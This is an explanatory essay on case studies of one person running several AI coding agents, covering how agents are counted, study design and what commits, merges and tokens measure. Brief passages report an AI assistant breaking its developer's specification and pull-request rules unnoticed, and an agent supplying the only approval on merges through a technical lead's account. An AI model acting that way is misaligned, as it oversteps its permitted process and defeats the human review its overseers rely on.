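# Case studies of one person running several AI agents at once: what they can and cannot show

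## What it means for one person to run several AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. The software engineer Simon Willison, in *78 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, describes agents as large language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

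Programmers took up agents early, plausibly because code is much easier to check than an essay or a lawsuit (Willison, 2026, *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*). Code mostly either works or doesn't, and an agent can run it to find out. An agent that tests its own work can carry on for a while without help, so the person who started it is free to start another. In October 2025, Willison wrote that he had been hearing for some time from engineers who routinely ran several agents at once (Willison, 2025, *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*).

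Some people who run several AI agents at once now publish case studies reporting how many agents they ran and how much they produced. Readers take these cases as evidence of how much one person can produce with agents, or of how many agents one person can keep under control. Whether a case supports either conclusion depends first on what the person was doing and how the agents were counted.

### An hour of the work

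An operator is the person who directs the agents and answers for what they produce. She might start the morning with a list of open bug reports. She picks one, writes a task for it (often just a link to the report and a sentence or two about the fix), and starts an agent. That session, from when she dispatches the task until it ends, is a run. Without waiting for it to finish, she starts another run on a different bug and a third on a small feature.

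Each agent usually works in its own copy of the code, so that two of them don't edit the same file at once. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can create linked copies called worktrees, but Willison made a fresh copy instead, often in a temporary folder. An agent may stop to ask a question, for example what a feature should do when a user has no account. Software alerts the operator, who can answer in a line. *You should be using a meta harness for agents* (Garrit, 2026) describes tools that start sessions on demand and notify the operator when one has finished or needs input.

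By half past, one run has ended in a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it into the main code. She reads the change, tries it out, and either merges it or sends it back with a correction. Then she starts the next run. If she merges three pull requests in the hour, her throughput, or output per unit of time, is three pull requests per hour. Her supervision is harder to see in the record. It consists of noticing when an agent's work needs a decision or a correction, and making it in time.

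Practice varies a good deal around this pattern. In *just talk to it*, published in October 2025 under the name steipete, Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw, described running his agents mainly in one folder instead of in separate copies of the code. He instructed each agent to commit (record in the version history) only the files it had edited. He preferred this setup because he could test several changes together by clicking through one running version of his product. When a run took longer than he expected, he interrupted it, asked for its status, and then helped, stopped or resumed it. This is a fairly pure form of supervision, and it depends on him having a good idea beforehand of how long the job should take.

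In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Dan Holloran (2026) describes an unattended computer that starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day. The agent sorts through reported issues, repairs failing automated checks and builds features he filed the night before. He then reviews and merges the pull requests. Each of his eight repositories (a repository stores one project's code and its history) can contain a program, used here to mean a continuing line of agent work with its own goal, made up of many runs.

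Running several agents at once takes attention. Garrit finds that parallel sessions suit bug fixes and small features, but sometimes still goes back to a single agent for larger work to avoid switching between contexts.

### Four meanings of "I run N agents"

The simplest meaning is running several agents at once on one project. Steinberger did this in October 2025 with three to eight agents in a grid of terminal windows, usually working on one main feature and some smaller, loosely related tasks. He had to keep the agents from interfering with each other's work, but he had only one product to keep track of.

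N can also count separate programs, such as Holloran's eight repositories. Programs and runs need separate counts, because eight programs don't imply eight runs at the same moment. In Holloran's account, the computer wakes up and starts *a* session, which then works on all eight. Several repositories also don't always mean several kinds of work. Willison writes in *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”* that in November 2025 he had six terminal windows open on six repositories, "probably my most extreme case of parallel agents yet". But all six agents were following the same instructions, to upgrade a plugin for a new release of his software, so he could ask much the same questions about each result. Six unrelated products would have been far more demanding. A post by David Wilson, which Willison quotes in *33 posts tagged “productivity”*, describes people with three screens of unrelated projects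 "they have little hope of maintaining".

In another arrangement, the operator talks mainly to a lead agent, which divides the work among helpers. Oliver Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, built a system this way in 78 hours, using 20 to 24 hours of his own time. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a larger version from the coding-tool company Cursor, in which planner agents split a goal into smaller and smaller tasks and worker agents carry them out. With such a system, the number of agents can reach the hundreds without the operator writing any more instructions. Steinberger avoided helpers because he found it harder to see what they were doing and to steer them than with agents in their own windows.

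Finally, N may be the number of open sessions, many of them idle. Kevin London (2026), in *not faster but wider*, reports ten Claude Code terminals open, with four or five designs in progress at the same time.

A made-up example shows how much the counts can differ. At eleven in the morning, an operator has ten terminal windows open. Four each have an agent working on her web shop. Another has a lead agent that is rebuilding a data importer and has started six helpers, which have no windows of their own. One more has last night's finished change to a documentation site, waiting for her review. The remaining four have been idle since yesterday. By the end of the day, she has merged twelve pull requests.

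| What she counts | N | Merged pull requests per "agent" that day |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on one project (the shop) | 4 | 3 |
| Separate programs | 3 | 4 |
| Helpers started by one lead agent | 6 | 2 |
| Sessions open | 10 | 1.2 |

She could truthfully report any of these figures. Someone who counted every agent at work would get eleven (four runs, the lead agent and its six helpers), and someone who added up every run of the day might get thirty, although there were never thirty at once. At eleven o'clock, six things could need her attention (four runs, one lead agent and one finished change), which matches none of these figures. She would learn of a helper's mistake only if the lead agent reported it or she found it in the final result.

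### Three reported cases

The largest of the well-known figures, 50 agents for one engineer, is also the most weakly sourced. It appears in Bill Doerrfeld's *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026), a December 2026 report on the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that makes Kiro, a coding product built around agents. Doerrfeld attributes the figure to Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, but only paraphrases her as describing one engineer on the team running up to 50 agents at once. That is a maximum, though the headline reads like a staffing ratio. Where Doerrfeld quotes Kam directly, she is talking about planning the work so that "each agent can run with as little interruption as possible".

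His article also describes agents planning, implementing, reviewing, fixing and opening pull requests simultaneously, so the fifty probably include helpers. If each change occupied five agents, one per job, fifty agents would be working on ten changes. That division is a guess, but it fits the published figure, and ten changes at once is much less startling than fifty. It also matters that Kam was describing a product her employer sells.

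Steinberger's case circulates as 5 to 10 agents and 6,600 commits in a month. In the source, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Fridman, the interviewer, gives the 6,600 commits for January 2026 and adds "Probably more". Steinberger doesn't dispute the figure and answers that he could do more if agents were faster. He puts the number of agents at "between four and 10", depending on how much he had slept and how hard the tasks were, so it varied by a factor of more than two in his ordinary practice. Taken at face value, these figures give about 213 commits a day, or between 21 and 53 per agent. His agents make their commits themselves, so the total mostly records what they did and doesn't show how much of it he looked at. On the front page of his blog, steipete, he summarizes a later post as "Why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by."

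Willison's reports are the most useful of the three, because he wrote down his doubts and kept writing as his practice changed. At first he thought parallel agents made little sense, because someone has to review generated code and he could barely keep up with one model. By October 2025 he was running several, having found work that needed little review: research he would throw away afterwards, explanations of existing code, small maintenance jobs, and changes he had specified so closely that he could check them quickly. He hadn't become a faster reviewer, and still handled only one significant change at a time.

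Willison showed signs of strain within months. In February 2026 he lost track of an entire feature among his various copies of the code and recovered it from session logs. In April he said that he could set four agents to work on four problems and be "wiped out for the day" by about 11 AM. In May, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for production software, and that he felt guilty about it. He argued that engineers in large organizations also rely on other teams' code without reading it, but acknowledged that agents, unlike those teams, have no reputation to lose. He also worried that each time unreviewed code worked, he would become more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

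By August Willison was more settled. In a post collected in *71 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, he argued that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. He may well be right, and he still reviews closely when the stakes are high, as when he and a colleague spent almost a week on a set of security fixes that September. But his original objection was about how fast he could read, and none of these posts show him reading faster. He changed which work he read, while the models were also getting more reliable. Other engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same limit. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely Orosz in *New trend* that he had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review!"

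### Existence, effect and capacity

People use case studies like these to support three different claims. The first is that one person ran these agents and got this output. This claim requires records that an outsider can check, such as the merged code, its dates, and logs showing that the runs overlapped under one person's direction.

A claim of effect is the stronger claim that concurrency raised the output. Supporting it requires a comparison with what the same operator would have produced in the same period by working another way, such as with one agent at a time. A single case normally has no such comparison. Orosz raised this concern in his piece on the trend, asking whether parallel agents make engineers more productive or only make them feel that way. Steinberger's remark about faster agents is his judgment of what was holding him back, and it doesn't provide the missing comparison.

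To show that an operator has the capacity to run several agents, a study must show that the operator supervised all the agents' work adequately. This requires a quality standard set in advance and a measure of how many of the agents' errors the operator caught in time as the number of runs or programs grew. Estimates of fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy, are not enough, because an operator can keep ten agents busy and miss half their mistakes.

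A single case can be strong evidence that something is possible but leave open what running several agents adds and how much one person can supervise. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator without formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform that is now in production. The agent's effect looks unusually clear, because she could not have built the platform without one. But this is the effect of having an agent at all, and it is no evidence about running several at once. The case also leaves open how much she could supervise, because she could never realistically have read all the code. The researchers had to use interviews and project records to work out where her control over the software lay.

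In a controlled experiment, 16 developers did matched tasks with and without *ParallelPilot* (2026), a control panel for parallel coding sessions. With the panel, they reported that they worked more efficiently, kept better track of their agents and could comfortably supervise more sessions at once. The paper nevertheless concludes that making parallel work easier to monitor does not by itself make it easier to verify that work or to step in when an agent goes wrong.

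## How single-operator case studies are designed

Willison and Steinberger left useful records of running several agents, but neither set out to study himself. In a case study, the researcher decides what to record and for how long, then explains how the conclusions follow from the record. In *Guidelines for conducting and reporting case study research in software engineering*, Runeson and Höst (2009) describe a case study as an empirical study of something current in its real setting that draws on several sources of evidence. They also complain that software engineers use the term for anything from ambitious field research to toy examples.

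The main attraction of a case study is realism. It can follow an operator through months of real work with real users and deadlines, but the researcher can hold almost nothing constant. An experimenter can give two groups of operators the same task and change one thing between them, but the task usually has to be short and somewhat artificial. Runeson (2011) summarizes this trade-off in a table, listing case studies as high in realism and low in control, and experiments as the reverse.

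### From a working record to a study

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed account so far of one expert building a large system with agents. Over 12 weeks in spring 2026, one of its five authors, a software engineering professor, built a system that makes slides and readings accessible to people with disabilities. Large public universities in the US faced a legal deadline for this in April, and no mature open-source tool did the whole job. Claude wrote the code, and the professor inspected almost none of it because he wanted to test whether quality would hold up without inspection.

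The first design step is to bound the case by fixing who and what it covers and when it starts and ends. Here it covers one engineer, one new system and 12 weeks. A fixed end prevents the author from choosing to stop after a good week. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) reports on a similar single-developer project, an exam-grading application, and ends its counts at the last commit before the developer added a second variant of the product.

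Conditions can change during a case study even when its boundaries are clear. Partway through the professor's 12 weeks, the US Department of Justice extended the deadline by a year, and he switched from rushing out features to hardening the system. Any comparison of his early and late weeks therefore also compares work under deadline pressure with work without it.

The researcher then chooses the unit of analysis, the thing to count and compare. Runeson and Höst distinguish studying a case as a whole from studying several units inside it, such as subprojects. With a single operator, the unit could be the run, the program, the working day or the incident. Davis and colleagues chose the incident, an event the professor thought important enough to write down. This suits a study of how he responded to trouble. But it can't give a failure rate, because that requires counting the runs that went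 smoothly, and most of those produced no incident. A study of supervision capacity would have to count runs or programs instead.

The evidence comes from 88 field notes that the professor wrote during the project and from the team's analysis of the repository, which has 18,662 commits and about 1.6 million lines of code, tests and documentation. That works out to about one note and 222 commits a day. The notes record what he found striking, and the repository separately records what changed. Using both sources is a form of triangulation, and a conclusion that both support is stronger than one that rests on either alone.

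The team then coded the notes, sorting them into categories according to written rules (the codebook). For each incident, they wrote a memo on what triggered it, how the professor interpreted it, what he did, what happened, and how it seemed to affect the agents' later work. The professor led the writing of the codebook and revised it for 11 rounds, until it stabilized. Language models helped compare notes with draft categories and find matching evidence in the repository, but the authors made the final decisions. In the top-level categories, 72 of the 88 incidents held an engineering lesson. Of these, 35 concerned automatic controls and 20 concerned the software's architecture.

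To check the coding, a second author re-coded a sample of 10 incidents without seeing the professor's labels. The two agreed on 10 of 10 at the top level, 6 of 7 at the next and 5 of 7 at the third. Davis and colleagues call this high agreement, and it is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If the incidents are treated as a random sample, 5 of 7 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 29% to 96%. The second author also used the professor's codebook, so the check is much better evidence of whether a colleague can apply his categories than of whether that colleague would have arrived at the same ones. Re-coding also cannot recover events the professor never wrote down.

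The last step is to report who did what. Davis and colleagues disclose that the operator is an author, that he has sixteen years of professional experience, and that he had written about 100,000 lines of code before generative AI. The other authors' job was to help analyze the record and challenge his interpretations. Weber and colleagues disclose that their developer was also the system's user and the expert in its subject, and that an AI assistant drafted every section of their paper under her direction. Readers who know that one person both built and judged a system can give the judgment less weight, though disclosure doesn't remove the bias.

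Runeson and Höst expect the research questions to become more specific during the study, but they would treat a change of objective as a new study. They therefore recommend keeping a protocol, a running document that records the plan and every change to it, under version control. Someone can then tell what the researchers planned to look for from what they added after seeing the results.

### Turning failures into controls

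From these incidents, Davis and colleagues built a theory they call governance conversion. Agents change code so quickly that weaknesses in a project show up within days. The operator has to decide whether each failure is a one-off or an example of a recurring type. For a recurring type, he either changes the architecture so that agents can no longer make the mistake, or adds an automatic check that catches it. Later agents work inside the new limits. Faster work then exposes new types of failure, and the process starts again.

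In one example, the system had rules about which of its parts may interact, and the professor first had a crew of agents audit the code for violations. As the code grew, it exceeded the amount of text an agent can take in at once. The audits became expensive and inconsistent, and violations piled up. In response, he wrote a formal catalog of the system's components and then replaced the auditing agents, part by part, with ordinary programs that apply the rules the same way every time.

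In another incident, agents kept breaking project rules that nobody had given them. They usually fixed the resulting errors, but wasted time and tokens doing it. The professor built a tool that finds the rules that apply to the files a task will touch and adds them to the agent's instructions before the agent starts work.

An operator who has to notice every error himself will run out of attention as he adds agents. If the theory is right and he only has to notice each *type* of error once, he might be able to handle many more. But the evidence is stronger for some parts of the theory than for others.

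The professor's notes are the main evidence for which failures he thought mattered, why he treated some as recurring, and what he was trying to achieve with each response. The theory's claim that human judgment becomes the scarce resource also rests mostly on the notes. The repository is better evidence that the controls exist. The team found ten families of controls there, including 577 code checks written specially for the project. Tests, checks, documentation and tooling came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times the size of the product. The team could also trace mechanisms described in the notes to the corresponding commits.

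Neither source establishes that the controls kept the work fast. Repository activity rose while the professor was building the first versions and fell during the hardening stage. The controls may have slowed the work, the extended deadline may have reduced the pressure, or hardening may need fewer changes. Davis and colleagues say the benefits of controls tend to compound, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. The professor later applied his lessons to two smaller projects and made faster initial progress, but by then he also had months more practice.

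Quality is also hard to judge when the operator builds the checks. The professor once converted about 100,000 lines of the web interface to another programming language in two days, and the project's checks found no defects. But he had built those checks and hardly read the code, so a defect they didn't cover could easily have gone unnoticed. Users did report such problems, including documents that passed accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning.

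Davis and colleagues also don't report how many runs the professor had under way at any moment, or whether he missed more mistakes when more runs were under way. He must have had several agents working at once at least some of the time, since he built tools to share one machine among simultaneous copies of the code and used up between two and four of Anthropic's large subscription accounts each week. The case supports the claim that one person did this and offers a plausible explanation of how, but it doesn't measure how many agents he could supervise.

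### Why one case can support a theory but not a rate

One observation, even a random one, hardly narrows down a rate. Suppose a manager reads about the professor and asks what share of her engineers could do the same. If researchers had picked one engineer at random and that engineer had succeeded, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the share who could succeed would run from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower limit only to 69%. (For *n* successes in *n* attempts, the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/*n*.)

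The professor wasn't chosen at random either. Researchers choose cases on purpose, for example because they seem typical, extreme or especially revealing. Runeson and Höst admit that in practice many are chosen because they were available. George and Bennett, in their guide to case studies in the social sciences, warn against choosing a case merely because it is interesting or comes with ample data. Someone who has just spent three months building software with agents has a case that is interesting and comes with ample data, and people whose attempts stopped after a week are much less likely to write a paper.

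A case also has many more variables than data points, a point Runeson and Höst take from Robert Yin, who wrote a standard handbook on the method. The professor's skill, the model, the deadline, the subject matter and the brand-new codebase all contribute to a single outcome, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Runeson and Höst conclude that a case study will never produce statistically significant results.

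Yin writes that case studies generalize "to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes", in a passage reproduced by BetterEvaluation, an online resource on evaluation methods. He calls this analytic generalization and divides it into two steps. Researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, then use the theory to identify other situations in which similar things should happen.

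In the professor's case, the first step is the argument that recurring failures had to be turned into automatic controls for the work to stay fast. The second is a set of predictions about other projects. For example, Davis and colleagues predict that as agents get faster, teams that depend on human review will let more defects through, while teams that depend on automatic controls won't. They suggest testing this with controlled experiments. If review-based teams did just as well at high speed, that would be evidence against the theory, however well it fits the professor's 12 weeks.

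A single case can also challenge a theory, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. The professor's project would count heavily against the claim that nobody can build a deployed system of this size with agents without reading most of the code, but it would count very little against the weaker claim that most people can't.

A case is a stronger test of a claim when its conditions make the claimed result less likely. Weber and colleagues argue that checking whether software is correct becomes the bottleneck once code takes little effort to write. Their developer was unusually well placed to check, since she was both the user and the subject expert and could look at the running program within minutes, but checking still held the project back. A bottleneck that appears under such favorable conditions probably appears under worse ones too, so this case supports the claim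 more strongly than the same finding from a project where the experts were hard to reach.

Yin adds that a finding from one case becomes much more credible when other cases produce similar results, and when the researchers have considered rival explanations. Runeson and Höst, again following Yin, suggest choosing a further case where the theory predicts either the same result or a different result for a known reason. Weber and colleagues compare their project with the professor's and find their observations consistent with each of his team's testable predictions. They count this as corroboration from a second person but not as an independent test of the method, because both projects used Anthropic's models and started from scratch.

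They also present the two cases as a contrast, describing the professor as neither a user of his system nor an expert in its subject. That may overstate the difference, since he ran slides from his own courses through it. Both operators were also trained software engineers who teach the subject, and this shared background is a possible rival explanation for why they chose the same remedies and noticed the same lessons. A case whose operator has a different background would help more than another case with a professor.

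### Six projects under one operator

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) seems at first much closer to the question of how much one person can run. Hua, an independent researcher, built and operates a system that serves six business projects, mostly in healthcare and elderly care. The system schedules agent runs, carries information from one run to the next, and tests results outside the agents' reach. According to an earlier talk by Hua, the operator reviews only each task's goal and the evidence that it was met.

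Hua wants rules for deciding whether a given mechanism or failure belongs to the harness of a single run, to the layer that coordinates many runs, or to the particular industry a project serves. An agent's harness is the software around the model: its tools, its permissions and the loop that drives it. Hua uses the six projects as examples and doesn't compare running six projects with running one.

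The history is also short, with 202 commits in the system's own repository over about four weeks, from September 6 to October 3, 2026. Of these, 73 had messages containing the letters "fix", though Hua notes that this search would also match words like "prefix".

The paper's most careful measurement compares two execution backends that drive the same family of coding agent, one through its native protocol and the other through its command line. Hua gave both the same model, instructions, code and permissions. Each backend attempted 12 small test cases twice, in a fresh session each time, for a total of 48 runs. The cases covered analysis, planning, defects and work under constraints.

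The two backends had nearly identical results. With each one, all ten runs that had to write code passed independent functional tests. The native backend followed the strict formatting and editing rules in 23 of 24 runs and the command-line backend in 22 of 24. All three failures involved where the agent put new tests in a file. The native backend's median time was lower, at 40.96 seconds against 45.28, but it was faster in only 13 of 24 pairs. Hua does not claim that the backends differ in speed or that they are equivalent, and notes that ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true success rate of 69%.

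In the second comparison, Hua's system and a general-purpose desktop agent used the same model to fix the same defect, in which a page kept displaying a request for clarification after the user had answered it. Hua wrote 73 checks before either system delivered its fix. The original program failed 50 of them, and both fixed versions passed all 73. Yet one fixed version still had a page that displayed "clarification needed" after the user had answered, a state that none of the checks covered. One attempt per system is too few to rank the two. The comparison does show that both could repair this defect, and that checks written in advance can miss a closely related fault.

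Neither comparison varies concurrency, the number of runs or projects the operator has under way at once. The first changes the software that drives a run, and the second changes the whole system around the agent. In both, Hua assesses separate runs one by one, regardless of how many others are under way. None of the seven hypotheses Hua proposes for future testing is about concurrency either.

Hua reports that the counts of runs, tasks, pull requests and human interventions for each project had not yet been extracted from the logs, so a reader can't tell how evenly the work was divided among the six projects or how often Hua had to step in. Hua took part in at least one task, which involved a defect in a medical form, and so doesn't count that delivery as unattended.

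The incident records have a similar gap. Hua coded 18 failures from the system's history. Ten originated in the layer that coordinates runs, five in machines or outside services, and two within a single run; one had no clear origin. For 10 of the 18, the records don't show which control should have caught the problem earlier. Hua rightly treats this as a finding about the evidence, since judging how well an operator supervises requires knowing when someone or something should have noticed a problem.

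To test the classification rules, Hua had two separate instances of a language model apply them to 26 mechanisms and 20 failures from other published work. The instances agreed on all the mechanisms. For each failure, they classified where the error began, which control missed it, and what the fix changed, and they agreed on 18 or 19 of the 20 failures for each question. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.86 and 0.93 for the failures.

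In 30 of the 60 comparisons on failures, both coders had coded the cause, the control or the fix as undetermined, unrecorded or absent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than its apparent advantage over the professor's re-coding suggests. They also came from the same model family and might miss the same things. Hua's protocol requires a human second coder for the system's own history, but no one had done that coding yet. The agreement therefore supports the rules as applied to other people's systems, while Hua's account of the six projects remains unchecked.

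### When the operator is also the judge

The first-person method can capture an operator's reasoning, which is hard to see from outside. A commit can show when someone added a check, but not that he first blamed the model, then suspected his own instructions, and finally decided that the architecture was at fault. The professor's notes preserve some of that reasoning, whereas the researchers in the healthcare-platform case had to reconstruct how the operator kept control. Davis and colleagues also report that the professor's use of agents became obsessive and harmed his relationships and his body, which would have been hard to see from outside too.

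In a single-operator case study, one person designs the system, operates it, and judges how well it worked. This can bias the result even if the person is honest, because they choose which tests to run and which failures to write about, and after three months of hard work they would naturally want the project to have been worthwhile.

Runeson and Höst distinguish a case study, which strictly speaking only observes, from action research, in which the researcher tries to change the thing under study. The professor's project was partly action research. Over six of his 12 weeks he gave four talks about it, and the talks helped him turn his intuitions into explicit concepts. He may then have responded to later failures with new controls partly because he had come to think in those terms. To the extent that he did, the later incidents are weaker evidence for the theory than the earlier ones. The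 talks also brought in little outside criticism, since the team described the audiences as uncritical.

Different safeguards answer different biases, and each leaves something out:

| Bias | Safeguard | Example | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering events in a way that fits the outcome | Notes written at the time | The professor's 88 field notes, in Davis and colleagues | Events he didn't notice or didn't think worth noting |
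| Noticing only certain events | Automatic logs, with a stated rule for picking incidents from them | Weber and colleagues took every recorded incident that changed their process, or in which a defect passed the tests and surfaced in use | Events that left no trace in the commits or notes |
| Interpreting events to fit the theory | Outside coders who can't see the first coder's labels | A co-author re-coded 10 incidents for Davis and colleagues | Bias in the codebook and in the choice of incidents |
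| Reporting wrong or flattering numbers | Released logs and data | Hua released the results of all 48 backend runs | Errors in whatever stays private |
| Judging one's own results kindly | Checks written before the work, and reviewers who don't know which version they are judging | Hua wrote 73 checks in advance but had no blinded reviewers | Faults that the checks don't cover |

Logs are probably more useful than notes for studying supervision, because operators can't note what they miss. In a study by Weber and colleagues, a developer required each change to start from a written specification, and on the fifth day of the project she also required changes to go through a pull request. That same day, the AI assistant broke both rules. Only five of the day's 39 code commits had a specification, and eight changes to the user interface went in without a test. She didn't notice at the time, but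 the commit history showed it clearly afterwards. She then blocked the assistant from writing to the main branch, and 22 of the next 27 code changes had a specification. If she had relied on her impressions of the day, the study might have lacked its best evidence about oversight.

But logs have to be detailed enough for the researcher to answer the question. In Hua's desktop-agent comparison, a set of tests produced 9 failures and 10 errors inside a restricted environment, and 7 failures and 12 errors outside it. The original summary attributed the problems to the restrictions. However, Hua had kept only the totals, not the individual test results or a record of whether anything else had changed between runs. When Hua revisited the episode for the paper, its origin had to be coded as undetermined.

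Data for individual runs let people catch simpler mistakes too. Hua recalculated the backend comparison from the 48 separate results and found that an earlier summary had swapped the two backends' median times. Outsiders can now repeat that calculation, but they can't check the rest of the case because its logs, code changes and settings haven't been released. Davis and colleagues published a detailed catalog of the professor's controls, which other engineers could try, but their statement on open materials doesn't list the field notes or the commit history.

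## What commits, hours and other counts measure

An outsider with the right logs can check whether an operator made 6,600 commits in a month. It is harder to tell how much useful work those commits represent. Most figures in single-operator case studies come from software that records events for purposes other than measuring work. Git records commits so that programmers can trace and undo changes, and model providers record tokens to bill customers. These counts rise with useful work, but they also rise for many other reasons.

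### One researcher's 115 days

In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026) gives one of the fullest sets of counts for a single operator and is frank about their weaknesses. Alzahrani, a physician and public-health researcher in Jeddah, studied his own work from January 31 to May 25, 2026. He used a Discord chat to direct agents running on Steinberger's OpenClaw. The agents worked on manuscripts, teaching materials, software and administration, and memory files carried notes from one session to the next.

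He organized his counts in a framework called PARE-M (Persistent Agentic Research Environment Measurement), which requires every metric to have a numerator, a denominator, a time window and a rule for computing it. This is sensible, because readers can't interpret "five outputs a day" without knowing what counts as an output and which days the author left out.

| Metric | How Alzahrani computed it | Result |
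|---|---|---|
| Active-day fraction | Days with at least one logged event from the main agent, divided by all days | 96 / 115 = 0.835 |
| Records | Log entries left after removing duplicates | 75,671 |
| Active time | Gaps between events, each capped at 30 minutes, added together | 579.7 hours |
| Cache share | Tokens reused from earlier requests, divided by all tokens (May 1–25 only) | 82.9% |
| Output rate | Notes of finished or delivered work, divided by active days | 482 / 96 = 5.02 a day |
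| Governance-event rate | Notes of failures, verifications, corrections or new rules, divided by active days | 889 / 96 = 9.26 a day |
| Breadth | Kinds of work found in the files | 10 |

Three of the seven measures (records, active time and breadth) are totals without a denominator, so Alzahrani doesn't quite meet his own requirement. The active-day fraction has a denominator, but a single event makes a day active, so a day on which one scheduled job ran counts the same as a day of intense work.

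The system also had 17 configured agent directories, folders that each set up one role. A directory exists whether or not anything is running, so the count does not show how many agents worked at once. Alzahrani notes that the number "does not imply equal activity", and 4,309 of the 5,760 session files, about three quarters, belonged to the main agent.

To find out how many agents worked at once, a researcher needs to know when each session was active. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calculated the overlap between sessions using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. While at least one session was active, the heaviest user averaged at least 2.32 main agents, or 2.74 including their helpers. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents. Alzahrani does not report how much his sessions overlapped, so his 17 directories are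 compatible with an average close to one agent at a time.

### Commits and lines of code

The size of a commit depends on habit, so commit counts are an unreliable measure of progress, though people often use them as one. An operator who adds a sentence to her instructions telling her agent to commit after every small step may get ten commits from a bug fix that would otherwise have produced one.

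Commits from agents are also hard to identify. Some tools add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that names the agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) warns that marked commits account for only part of AI-assisted work, because some tools don't add trailers and some projects ban them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) excludes OpenAI's Codex from one analysis because its commits carry no marker. Even when there is a marker, it shows who committed or labeled a change, which may not be who wrote it.

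Lines of code measure the size of a change, but agents can write long code as easily as short code, so extra lines may add only maintenance work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day reached eight times their earlier level in the second quarter of 2026, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) includes an organization that went from about four million AI-generated lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. The practitioner who described this had no way to work out what the lines were worth.

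Lines of code have some connection to the amount of work done. For one METR employee, the number of lines committed in a day explained about 46% of the variation in a language model's estimates of how long that day's tasks would have taken by hand. This figure probably overstates the connection, because the model's input included the code changes.

Counts of committed lines also leave out code the agent wrote and then discarded. *SWE-chat* (2026) distinguishes coding efficiency, the share of all the lines an agent wrote that end up in the commit, from code survival rate, the share of lines in the agent's final version that the operator keeps. If an agent writes 1,000 lines in a session and replaces 500 of them itself, and the operator keeps 400 of the remaining 500, its coding efficiency is 40% and its code survival rate is 80%. The survival rate would be 100% if the operator accepted everything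 without reading it.

Code quality can get worse while the numbers of commits and lines rise. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates that projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent had 36% more commits per month and added 77% more lines after adopting it. Warnings from automatic code analysis also rose by 18%, and code complexity by 35%. A case study that reported only commits and lines would leave out these signs of lower quality.

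### Merged pull requests

In a single-operator project, the operator is usually the one who accepts changes, so a merge is weaker evidence of useful output than it would be if someone else had to accept them. Yining Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests made with Claude Code. The author merged 95% of them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was under half an hour.

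Yining Hua concludes that a merge shows only that the developer considered the work done. An operator can therefore merge more pull requests by splitting her work into smaller ones or by checking each one less carefully. Before they switched to newer models, developers in the study were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so that share had little room to rise however good the new models were.

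Review is more common in some public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human pull requests. That study averaged over projects, whereas Yining Hua followed individual developers. The main group in Hua's study opened about 70% of their pull requests in their own repositories, and someone running several agents alone is probably closer to that situation.

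A recorded review may not involve a second person. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) had to count AI-written reviews as third-party reviews when they came from a maintainer's account. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites Adam Manji's study of a financial-technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the 263 merges made under this rule, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

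### Tokens and messages

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and operators sometimes cite the total as a measure of how much work their agents did. Alzahrani recorded 73,950,305 tokens between May 1 and May 25. About 1% (754,633) were output. Cache reads, in which the model reuses text that the provider stored from an earlier request, made up 82.9% of the total.

An agent usually reprocesses the whole conversation at each step. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the agent takes ten steps, writing 50 tokens in each, it processes about a million tokens and writes 500. Alzahrani takes the high cache share as a sign that stored context was central to his work. It may have been, but long agent sessions would probably produce a high share even if it wasn't.

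More output tokens don't necessarily mean more results. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which encouraging a model to write tests raised its output tokens by 19.8%, but the model solved 359 of 500 tasks with or without the encouragement.

Message counts seem closer to measuring human effort. Alzahrani's logs contain 8,059 messages in the user's role, or about 84 per active day. He describes these as human input events but "not equal to effort". "Yes" and a two-page brief each count as one message. The count also rises when an agent misunderstands and the operator has to explain the task again.

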